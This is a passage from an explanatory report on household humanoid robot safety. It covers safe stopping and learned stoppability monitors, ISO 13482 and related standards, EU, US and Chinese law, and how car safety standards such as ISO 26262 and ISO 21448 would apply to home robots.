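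The controller models the water as a pendulum, in this case 21 millimetres long, hanging inside the container. Twenty times a second, it calculates the fastest stop that would keep the pendulum within the limit over the next two seconds. A plan is therefore ready whenever the alarm comes, and the controller keeps updating it during the stop.

The plan depends on an accurate model of the load. When Hynninen and Kyrki made the pendulum 50% too long, the water tilted by 8.1 degrees. When they made it 50% too short, the water tilted by only 1.8 degrees, but the stop took 0.99 seconds. A kitchen robot would have to estimate the pendulum's length for every mug and bowl, and they warn that the method may not suit containers with complicated shapes. They also assumed that the water was level when the stop began and that the arm was free to move in any direction.

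A category 0 stop could do none of this, because it cuts the power that the controller needs to steer the arm. The gentle stop needs motors, sensors and software to keep working for 0.87 seconds after the alarm. It also needs an earlier alarm. Tsai and colleagues imagine a person stepping into the path of a robot that is carrying a container, first empty and then full of water. The robot's usual stop works when the container is empty but throws water at the person when it is full. A gentler stop protects the person from both the collision and the water only if the robot starts braking sooner.

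### Predicting whether a stop will work

A stoppability monitor is a learned model that estimates, while the robot is moving, whether the robot would fall or hit something if it began to stop now. It can trigger a stop while a safe one is still likely.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network monitor to predict whether a G1 humanoid could stop safely at a given moment while picking up an object from a conveyor cart and carrying it elsewhere. They copied recorded moments of the task into a simulator and started the stop controller from each. They labelled a moment safe if the simulated robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything, and unsafe otherwise. After training the network on these labels, they ran more simulations around the moments where its predictions had been poor and retrained it.

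On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor caught 94.1% of the unsafe moments but raised a false alarm in 30% of the safe ones. Most unsafe moments in this task were collisions rather than falls, with the upper body hitting something on its way to the stopping posture while the legs stood still. A monitor trained on such cases partly learns the layout of one work area, so it may be less reliable in a home, where people often move furniture. In simulation, greater floor friction reduced the share of unsafe moments caught from 88.8% to 74.7%, which is a concern in homes with both tiles and rugs.

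Sun and colleagues argue that with a cautious threshold their monitor catches more than 99% of unsafe states and so satisfies SIL 2, the second of four levels on another integrity scale. This doesn't hold for a household robot, because SIL 2 allows a failure rate of up to 1% per demand only for protections needed at most about once a year. For protections in frequent or continuous use, it allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. At the cautious threshold, the monitor missed 0.62% of unsafe states in simulation. If a robot entered one unsafe state an hour, the monitor would miss one about every 160 hours. Not every miss would hurt anyone, but that rate is about 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit for dangerous failures.

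The monitor's confidence score is not a failure rate either. During training, the researchers gave extra weight to the scarcer class of examples, which is sensible for catching danger but shifts the scores away from real frequencies. Without that weighting, training on safe and unsafe labels would in theory make the score match the true chance of a successful stop. Even a perfectly calibrated score would apply only to stops like those in the simulator. It would leave out the chance that the monitor's computer freezes or a joint sensor sends it a wrong angle, and a certified failure rate has to include such faults.

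A later system adds a fallback for when the robot seems unlikely to stop safely upright. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stop controller for the G1 together with two monitors. One predicts the chance that the stop will succeed, and the other predicts how close the robot will come to a dangerous height or tilt. The robot tries to stop upright only if both predictions have been acceptable for five readings in a row (a tenth of a second). Otherwise it goes into a damped fall, in which the motors resist the joints' movement. In simulation, the stop controller alone succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that began from recorded human movements it had not trained on.

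In a separate simulated test, the two monitors wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that would have failed. They also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded, about 48 for every wrong approval. That trade-off is reasonable in a laboratory, but next to a toddler, each wrong rejection would make a robot fall when it could have stayed on its feet. The stop controller also receives no camera images, so it cannot detect whether its braking step will land on a child's hand.

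On the real G1, the hardest of five movements failed in 28 of 30 attempts, as the monitor had predicted. The three easiest failed in 5 of 90. The researchers had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred these failures from the monitors' readings. The hardware test is therefore not fully independent of the system it was meant to check.

### Controlled collapse, kneeling and wheels

In a controlled collapse, the robot falls in a way intended to reduce harm. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the founder of Neura Robotics gives an unresponsive knee joint as an example of a fault that could trigger one. An advantage over balancing is that a robot lying on the floor needs no power to stay there.

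The difficulty is getting the robot to the ground safely. Slowing its fall normally requires working motor drives, but a motor with short-circuited windings resists turning even without power. A designer could use this to slow a collapse after a total power failure. The motors would have to absorb much of the 265 joules that a 30-kilogram robot releases in falling.

Kneeling would come closer to an ordinary category 1 stop. The software would lower the robot onto its knees, and the power could then go off, provided the kneeling pose is stable by itself. If kneeling lowered the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres, a later topple would release about 147 joules instead of 265. But the robot needs working legs, working balance software and a clear patch of floor to kneel, so kneeling doesn't help if any of these is suddenly lost. It makes more sense as a habit, because a robot that kneels whenever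 it is waiting spends less of the day depending on its balance.

A broad wheeled base avoids most of the trouble, because it can stand without power from the start. (A robot that balances on two wheels gains nothing, and belongs with the humanoids.) Wheels cannot climb ordinary stairs, and a wheeled robot can still tip if it brakes too hard. On a level floor the limit is roughly

a = g·b/h,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, b the distance from the centre of mass to the front edge of the base, and h the height of the centre of mass. With b = 0.25 metres and h = 0.4 metres, the robot can brake at up to 6.1 metres per second squared, if its tyres grip, and stop from walking pace in 0.23 seconds. Lifting a heavy box could raise h to 0.6 metres and cut the limit to 4.1.

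With the Siemens cell's other delays, a robot that stopped in 0.23 seconds with empty hands would need a separation of about 0.56 metres plus C, less than a third of the humanoid's distance. If the same robot carried a full cup and took 0.87 seconds to stop, as the fixed arm did, the distance would rise to nearly 1.6 metres.

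## Which robot safety standards and laws cover the home?

The main international safety standard for household robots with arms is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and is voluntary. The law does bind makers, but in the European Union and the United States a company can generally sell such a robot before any public body has inspected how safely it moves.

### Voluntary standards and binding law

A safety standard records what a committee of experts considers good practice. It becomes more than advice when a law, a customer or a court relies on it. EU authorities, for example, presume that a product meets the law's requirements if its maker followed a standard the EU has listed for that purpose. ISO 13482 gained this status under the EU's Machinery Directive. A maker can ignore the standard, but must then show some other way that the robot is safe enough.

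Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. Carole Franklin of A3 told ZDNet Korea that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification. Certification usually means paying an independent laboratory to check a product against a standard. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the Finnish branch of the testing company SGS had issued such a certificate for an industrial arm. Mantis says the arm has 47 safety functions, all at level d on the PL scale.

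### What ISO 13482 requires

The published edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers non-medical robots that help people in daily life, whatever the user's age or abilities. One of its three robot types, the mobile servant robot, moves around and does serving tasks such as handling objects, a description that fits NEO well. Where appropriate, the standard also covers the safety of pets and property. It excludes toys, industrial robots, medical devices and anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour.

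The standard groups hazards under 15 headings, including battery charging, sharp shapes, collisions, navigation errors and people failing to notice the robot. The maker must also look for further hazards in its own design. It must consider people or animals jumping in front of the robot, uncertainty about the objects the robot handles, and wrong decisions by the robot.

The standard covers autonomous decisions under their own heading, in a clause about a page long. A maker following it has to consider that its robot might misjudge an object and pull something, such as a lamp or a pitcher, off a table. But the standard can't list every hazard in a home, so the result depends on how many the maker's engineers think of.

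For each safety function, the maker also needs an integrity level. The 2014 edition sets levels according to the function and the type of robot, using the scales of two machinery standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. ISO 13849 has a simple method for choosing a level, based on three questions: could the injury be serious, are people often exposed, and would they struggle to avoid it? For a robot that carries hot tea past a crawling baby several times a day, the answer to all three is yes. That leads to level e, which allows less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. (ISO 13482 may assign a different level to a particular function.)

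ISO 13482 gives less guidance on how much harm is acceptable. It leaves that judgement to the maker, depending on the robot's use, and states that no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed in 2014. Two makers could therefore both follow the standard and set different speed limits around children.

### A revision that has been nearly finished for over a year

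National standards bodies voted in late 2024 on the draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024). ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025 and still listed it as in the approval phase in June 2026. The 2014 edition was then still in force, and stays so until the new one is published. DIN's *Robotics* (2025) lists a planned German and European version.

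The 2024 draft makes several changes that matter in a home:

- It covers service robots used by professionals as well as by consumers, and drops robots that carry people.
- It adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts.
- It excludes cleaning robots that have their own standards, but covers a robot with several uses if one of them is within its scope. A humanoid that also vacuums therefore remains covered.
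- Its scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and, unlike the 2014 scope, does not mention pets.

The draft bases the integrity levels of safety functions on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and whether a person could avoid it. A 17-page annex covers these levels, while autonomous decisions still get only about a page. Both editions also warn that designers should consider whether the data in ISO 13855 suit children and elderly people. That standard is the source of the 1.6 metres per second used earlier for a person's approach.

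IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports a broader criticism from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The revision covers hazards, risk assessment and situations of use, but Lee objects that it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no enforcement mechanisms that could handle the complexities of human-robot interaction.

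The point about enforcement is true of every ISO standard, since ISO has no power to fine anyone or recall a product. The point about tests needs some qualification, because the 2024 draft has a section on verification for most hazards and gives example test methods for braking distance and for robots boarding a lift. Neither example covers how people and robots adapt to each other, which is where Lee's criticism is strongest. A braking test with a dummy would not show what happens once a toddler learns that running at the robot makes it stop, and starts doing it for fun.

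### Walking robots fall between two projects

ISO approved work on ISO 25785-1, the standard for robots that need power to stay upright, in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are drafting it. Their 36-month schedule, which Franklin calls fast for a standard, puts publication around May 2028. According to ZDNet Korea, the project covers any robot that may fall when it loses power, including four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels, because the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is.

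The standard is for industrial robots, and its drafters are limiting its scope to avoid overlap with ISO 13482. A humanoid in a living room would therefore come under ISO 13482, whose stability requirements are general, while the most detailed work on balancing robots is intended for factories. A maker of household robots could borrow from that work, but factory rules can assume trained adults and a controlled floor.

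A third project, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (working draft 25874), might help close the gap. It is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots, and was still at an early stage in April 2026.

### What four other standards add

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) is part of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, which The Robot Report says took nearly eight years to revise. It contains the force and pressure limits discussed earlier, but applies only to industrial robots. ISO 13849 explains how to design the parts of a control system that perform safety functions, and how to calculate which level they reach, from a to e. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in electronic systems, and the basis for ISO 26262, the standard for cars. It covers the whole life of a system, including how to specify, write, test and change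 its software, and its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. UL 3300 is an American and Canadian standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It covers fire, electric shock and dangerous movement in one document, which a laboratory can use to certify a consumer robot.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under both, the manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. For most machines, no third party checks this work before sale.

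The Regulation adds an exception for machine learning. If a system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU country to do such checks. A learned model that recognises a toddler and triggers a stop could well qualify. So could a learned balance controller like Figure's System 0, because ISO 13482 lists stability control among a robot's safety-related functions. But the Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and a maker could argue that the term excludes a network that stopped learning before delivery.

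It is also uncertain whether the Regulation applies to household robots. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules cover them. The European Commission's guide to the old Directive describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A robot that folds towels and loads the dishwasher arguably does housekeeping, and its Wi-Fi brings it under the radio rules.

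That reading is open to doubt. A general-purpose robot also opens doors and fetches things for people, which washing machines and vacuum cleaners don't do. The ISO draft also has an annex matching its requirements to those of the Machinery Regulation, so its drafters evidently expect machinery law to cover at least some service robots. The machinery reading seems better, but the wording doesn't settle the matter. The answer matters in practice because the radio rules let the maker assess mechanical safety itself and have no special procedure for learned safety functions.

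The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI will not apply to household robots sold before August 2027. Under the text adopted in 2024, AI that acts as a product's safety component is high-risk if the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. The AI's provider must then manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and test accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply to products from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay them until 2 August 2028, and to handle AI in machinery through the Machinery Regulation instead of applying the Act directly.

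The Cyber Resilience Act matters for physical safety because an attacker who takes control of a robot can hit someone with it. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also design connected products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years, which will change the software of robots that may be working near children.

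If a robot injures someone, the new Product Liability Directive makes compensation easier to get. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The maker can also be liable for a fault introduced by a later update, which matters for robots whose software changes often.

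### American law

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) does not approve ordinary consumer products before sale. It can write a mandatory standard when voluntary ones don't reduce a risk enough, and makers must then certify that their products comply. Products designed mainly for children need independent testing against the rules that apply to them. A robot for the whole family would normally not count as a children's product, even though children live with it.

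The CPSC has more power after a sale. A company must report to the agency within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. The agency can negotiate a recall or, after a hearing, order the company to repair the product, replace it or refund buyers. If the danger is imminent, the agency can ask a court to act sooner.

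These powers work best when a defect leaves a recognisable pattern, such as a series of fires from a bad batch of batteries. But a learned controller that responds wrongly to a toddler in one unusual pose might cause three injuries in three states, and each family might think its child's injury was a freak accident.

In California, the threat of a lawsuit partly serves the purpose that approval might serve elsewhere. Makers there have been strictly liable for injuries from defective products since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a 1963 case about a home power tool. A law in force since January 2026 also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

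### China's early standards

China is quickly writing standards specifically for humanoids. 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reports that regulators have approved the first six, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, such as for perception, decision-making and movement, and the sixth covers simulation testing. All six are voluntary, and national standards of this type become binding in practice only when a regulation cites them, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026).

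北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the standards advise a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. This is much slower than walking pace, but still above the pain-based speeds calculated earlier for a rigid 30-kilogram robot hitting an adult's chest or lower leg.

Other requirements concern ability more than safety. A robot should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, and at least 85% of attempts with fragile or easily deformed objects.

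Binding rules are at an earlier stage. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory humanoid standards in early December, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. Comments on the plan close on 9 December. According to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), the plan allows 18 months to draft each standard, so they could be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), which also cites an official forecast of over 100,000 for the year.

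A separate draft rule would give every robot made in China a unique identity code, which would help a maker find all the robots with a faulty part or software version.

### A 30-kilogram humanoid in Germany and California

Suppose a company wants to sell a walking, 30-kilogram household robot with Wi-Fi and learned control.

A manufacturer needs no government permit to sell a household robot in Germany. It has to work out which EU rules apply, carry out the assessments for machinery, radio and battery safety, and attach the CE mark. If it sells the robot before 20 January 2027, it can assess the mechanical safety and control software itself. After that date, it may need a notified body to assess learned safety functions. It could also pay a laboratory for Germany's voluntary GS mark, which stands for "tested safety". The market surveillance authorities of the German states can demand the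 technical file, test the robot and take it off the market, but they normally choose which products to examine after the products go on sale.

In California, a household robot's radio needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission, and its lithium battery has to pass transport tests before anyone can ship it. State law requires connected devices to have reasonable security features. None of these rules requires approval of how the robot moves around people. UL 3300 certification is optional, though a retailer or insurer might insist on it.

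For the software, the difference is in a few components. The German column is based on the assumption that the robot counts as machinery and its networks as self-evolving.

| Software | Who must check it before sale in Germany, from 20 January 2027 | Who must check it before sale in California |
|---|---|---|
| Learned person detector that triggers a stop | Maker and notified body | No specific duty |
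| Learned balance controller | Maker and notified body, if staying upright counts as a safety function | No specific duty |
| Hand-written speed limit in the motor drives | Maker | No specific duty |
| Model that plans and performs chores | Maker | No specific duty |

A robot maker in California would be reckless not to check its own software, given what a lawsuit could cost, but no law requires it to show anyone the results before it delivers its first robot.

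### Should makers wait for better standards?

The case for waiting for a standard is that families would otherwise be testing the robots before anyone has agreed how safe they must be. A baby in the house can't agree to the risks that an adult accepts by buying an early robot. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. A new standard won't make dangerous robots safe once a company has sold them, and it may not apply to them, since the ISO draft excludes robots made before its publication.

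No standard now in preparation would clearly settle what limits a household robot must meet around children. ISO 25785-1 is for industry, the revision of ISO 13482 may still let manufacturers set the limits for children, and China's mandatory standards are barely at the proposal stage. A company that waits until 2028 might still have to decide for itself how fast its robot may walk past a toddler.

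Committees also need practical experience to draw on when they write standards. E Lei, who heads standards work at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, told Beijing Daily (北京日报) that older industries usually reached mass production first and added standards gradually. China has started setting standards earlier, with minimum requirements meant to leave room for different designs. This is sensible for interfaces and test methods, but a committee with no experience of families living with robots would be guessing about how robots should behave in homes.

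Researchers can also learn without early deployment. They can measure impacts on child dummies in a laboratory, and should do so before a robot is used near a child. But a laboratory can't easily reproduce months of ordinary life, in which people stop paying attention, leave cables across the floor and let the dog sleep in the robot's path.

A limited release seems better than either extreme. It could start in homes without small children or frail adults, with the robot kept slow and blocked from handling hot liquids, and extend to other homes as evidence accumulates. 1X's decision to begin with employees and block cooking is a partial version of this. Outsiders will learn much from it only if 1X publishes its robots' near misses and the hours they spend near people. Neither the CPSC's reporting rule nor EU product law generally requires companies to publish this information.

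## What would car safety standards require?

Car makers manage the risk of faulty electronics with ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011. It covers only road vehicles, so no household robot has to meet it. A robot maker that followed it anyway would have to grade every danger its software could create and write the most critical code under strict rules. The standard would not help with a robot whose software works as designed and still fails to recognise a child. Two newer car documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, deal with that problem.

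ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) describes how ISO 26262 arranges the work in a V. Engineers go down the left side from the vehicle's function to detailed requirements and code, then up the right side, checking each piece against the requirement opposite it.

### Defining the item and finding its hazards

The work starts with the "item", the function under study. According to Schildbach's *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), an item must involve at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. For a household robot, the item might be "carry an open container of liquid across a home". Its definition would include limits, such as how full the container may be and whether the robot may use stairs. Schildbach warns that the number of requirements grows sharply for automated vehicles because they have to cope with so many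 conditions. A robot that enters unfamiliar kitchens has the same problem, which its maker can reduce by narrowing the item, for example to liquids below 50 °C.

Next, engineers list the ways the item could malfunction. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) does this for driverless vehicles in a depot. It considers what would happen if each function were lost, did too much, did too little or worked intermittently, and identifies eight hazards. For the carrying robot, these four kinds of malfunction would be a hand that lets go, an arm that accelerates too hard, brakes that are too weak and a grip that cuts in and out.

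A malfunction counts as a hazardous event only in combination with a situation. A robot hand that drops a pan over the sink makes a mess, but the same failure above a toddler could kill the child.

### Rating a pan of boiling water

Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* defines as no injury, light to moderate injury, severe injury with survival probable, and life-threatening or fatal injury. Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how often the situation arises. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm. In a car, the person involved is usually the driver, though the consultancy Kugler Maag notes that a pedestrian who can jump aside may count too.

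If any rating is zero, the event gets no safety level. Otherwise, as Schildbach explains, the three numbers can be added. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary good engineering is enough.

Suppose the robot carries an open pan with a litre of boiling water past a toddler, and its hand lets go. A litre spread two millimetres thick covers half a square metre, about the area of a toddler's skin. Much of the water would run off, but a scald over even a fifth of a toddler's body can be life-threatening, so a severity of S3 is reasonable. If the family cooks every day, the situation arises nearly every time the robot works, which suggests an exposure of E4. A toddler can't get out of the way, and a parent across the room can't catch the pan,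 so controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, which gives level D.

A milder case is a robot that bumps into an adult with a laundry basket. A bruise is S1, the situation is common (E4), and most adults could step aside (C2). These ratings add up to 7, which corresponds to ASIL A. The table shows how both results change with the assumptions.

| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Total | Level |
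|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water near a toddler, exposure counted by how often it happens | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| The same, exposure counted as a share of operating time | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| The same, with a stair gate that nearly always keeps the toddler out | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | A |
| Laundry basket bumps a typical adult | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | A |
| The same, with an alert adult who sees it coming | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |
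| The same, with a frail 85-year-old who falls and breaks a hip | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | C |

The second row needs explaining because the standard's guidance lets engineers measure exposure by frequency or by duration. Two minutes of carrying boiling water in an eight-hour day is 0.4% of the robot's operating time, and any duration below 1% is rated E2. Duration suits a fault that occurs at a random moment, such as a motor failing while the pan is in the air. Frequency suits a fault that stays hidden until the robot picks up something heavy. A careful team would rate both kinds of fault, but a team in a hurry could choose the method that gives a rating two levels lower.

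For such choices, car makers can use the German car industry association's standard exposure tables and the example ratings in SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018). The SAE guide covers only collision hazards in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes, so it doesn't cover scalds. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a toddler is underfoot while someone carries a pan.

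The final letter also hides large differences between hazards. *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes that ISO 26262 handles risk only implicitly, through the estimated ratings. In the table, a possible death behind a stair gate and a bruise from a laundry basket both get ASIL A. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), who tests robots at Figure but wrote in a personal capacity, similarly criticizes another common method, which multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection. A catastrophic failure with scores of 10, 1 and 1 gets the same 10 as a much milder one with 1, 1 and 10. The remedy for both methods is to keep the separate ratings and the reasons for them, so that others can dispute them.

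### From a safety goal to a test

For every event rated A to D, the engineers write a safety goal. The goal for the pan could be: "The robot must not spill hot liquid on a person." It carries ASIL D, and every requirement derived from it inherits that level. One chain might run as follows:

- **Functional requirement:** when the robot is carrying hot liquid and a person comes within two metres, it slows to a stop without spilling.
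- **Software requirement:** within 50 milliseconds of such a detection, the motion controller limits the arm's acceleration so that the liquid tilts by no more than five degrees.
- **Test:** a child-sized dummy enters the robot's path at various speeds and angles while the robot carries pans of different sizes, and engineers measure the delay and the tilt.

Traceability means anyone can follow this chain in both directions. If an engineer later changes the 50 milliseconds to 200 to save computing power, the link leads from that number back to the risk to a toddler.

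The standard allows a maker to split a demanding requirement between two redundant elements if each can meet the safety goal and the two are sufficiently independent. One ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, which are cheaper to develop. A camera-based person detector and a radar might qualify, but two neural networks that share a camera would not.

ISO 26262 also fits walking robots badly because, as Schildbach notes, it was written mainly for functions that become safe when switched off, such as cruise control. A humanoid carrying a full pan could fall and spill it if switched off. The second edition, from 2018, pays more attention to functions that must keep working after a fault, but the maker still has to define a safe state for the robot.

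### What ASIL D asks of the code

For hardware, ASIL D sets a target of no more than ten dangerous random failures per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 robots working ten hours a day would have about one of these failures every three years. Software has no such target because it does not wear out. Its faults are human mistakes that produce the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return.

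ISO 26262 therefore recommends different methods for writing and checking code at different safety integrity levels. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the standard's tables, which mark each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each level. A maker can choose other methods but should be able to justify them.

One highly recommended method is to use only a safer part of a programming language. For C, the usual choice is MISRA C, a set of rules that began in the British motor industry in 1998. It bans recursion, in which a function calls itself, because each call takes up more memory and a long chain of calls can overwrite important data. It also bans the standard functions for requesting extra memory while a program runs, because a robot in the middle of a step can do little if the request fails. Static analysis tools check many of these rules without running the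 program, and also look for errors such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For the instruction "if the load is hot and a person is near, slow down", a single test with a hot load and a nearby person runs every statement. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the robot does not slow down. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends a stricter measure that requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

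These measures reveal almost nothing about a learned model. The program that runs a neural network performs essentially the same multiplications for every image, so one photo of an empty hallway can exercise nearly all of its code. A person detector could therefore have almost complete coverage before anyone had tested it on an image of a child.

Freedom from interference stops less important software from disturbing critical software. If the speech recogniser shares a computer with the stop function, the maker must develop both to ASIL D or keep them properly apart. Schildbach lists the usual means:

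- Hardware protection prevents one program from writing into another's memory.
- A watchdog checks that critical tasks run on time.
- Checks on messages between computers detect corrupted data.

This matters for robots because developers often build them on general-purpose operating systems and open-source libraries that nobody wrote with ISO 26262 in mind.

ASIL D also calls for independent parallel redundancy, in which a second channel does the same job. This redundancy protects against a broken chip more reliably than against a programmer's mistake. Schildbach cites studies in which independent teams wrote the same program and often made the same errors. If both teams assumed that people are always upright, neither program would stop the robot for a crawling baby.

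A company can skip much of this process for software with a long record of safe use, but at ASIL D the company must show fewer than one incident per billion hours. The same fleet of 10,000 robots would take 27 years to accumulate a billion hours, and few control programs would go unchanged for that long.

### Toyota's throttle software

The dispute over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars shows why the standard so strongly emphasizes how engineers develop software. After drivers reported cars speeding up by themselves, the US road safety agency NHTSA asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry, whose software sets the throttle according to sensors in the accelerator pedal.

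NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code using static analysis and models of the control logic, and exposed six cars to electromagnetic interference. They found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. In theory, they said, it could happen if the main processor opened the throttle wrongly and the monitoring system failed to detect the error. They found no path through the code that led to this combination of failures, but added that this did not prove it was impossible.

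A U.S. Department of Transportation statement in February 2011 was much less cautious. It quoted the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The department blamed sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the accelerator, two problems for which Toyota had recalled nearly eight million vehicles. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) objected that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how it and NASA had reached their conclusions.

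In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, killing the passenger and injuring the driver. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had spent many months studying the source code for the plaintiffs, testified that the code was defective. According to Barr, corrupted memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle and also ran several of the fail-safes, and the watchdog might not detect the failure. Barr counted more than 80,000 violations of the 2004 MISRA C coding rules, and said the car's main memory lacked the error correction that NASA believed it had. Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised Toyota's safety process. Toyota denied that its software caused the crash. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

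Neither side could show what had happened inside that car's computer, because a corrupted bit leaves no trace after a restart. Many of the 80,000 MISRA violations were probably harmless, since a violation is not necessarily a bug. The testimony is suggestive evidence at best that software caused the crash.

It is stronger evidence about the limits of inspecting finished code. NASA's report states that it did not evaluate Toyota's processes for managing hazards during design, which were a large part of the plaintiffs' case. The two accounts therefore conflict less than the headlines did. NASA also found that Toyota's in-house coding standard made ordinary analysis tools less useful, so its engineers needed special tools and manual inspection. A maker that follows a public rulebook from the start makes it easier for outsiders to check its work. (Toyota could not have followed ISO 26262 for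 the 2005 Camry, since the standard did not yet exist.)

Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for a sound process. According to NASA, drivers typically reported unintended acceleration about once a year per 100,000 vehicles. At that rate, the owners of 10,000 household robots would make about one report every ten years.

### A child under a blanket

A household robot could step on a toddler hiding under a blanket on the living-room floor because its person detector classifies the blanket as laundry. This could happen even if the robot's cameras work, its computer has no faults and its code does what the engineers specified.

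ISO 26262 is of little use here because it deals with malfunctions. The third edition will keep that limit. Its draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, explicitly excludes nominal performance, or how well a system works when nothing is wrong.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the specification was incomplete or the system does not perform well enough. Engineers look for these weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, decide whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable, and change the design if it isn't. They also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet.

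For the hidden toddler, the trigger is the blanket. The detector's performance is insufficient because it depends on seeing a face or limbs. The specification may also be at fault if it requires the robot to avoid people but doesn't cover soft heaps that could hide one. A thermal camera might help, though a thick blanket can hide body heat. The robot could also stay off all soft objects, or ask an adult where the child is.

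Caution is harder for a household robot than for a car. A car can treat almost any large object in its lane as something to avoid, but a household robot may have to pick up and fold a crumpled blanket that could have a child under it. If the robot asked for help with every blanket, its owner would soon stop using it. A reasonable compromise might be to lift one corner slowly and look underneath, using so little force that a child there wouldn't be hurt.

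ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate abuse. ISO's *Road vehicles* gives an example of abuse: a driver uses a fake hand to fool a sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. An adult who tapes over the robot's camera to stop its warnings seems to be abusing it too. It would be odd to call it abuse when a two-year-old throws a blanket over the robot's head, so a maker should treat that as foreseeable misuse.

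A real accident may fit the pattern. Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* quotes David Garrett of the chip company Synaptics on a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger in 2022 because the child had not moved his hand before the robot made its move. By his account, the injury could have happened without any fault in the robot.

### Setting a target for the detector

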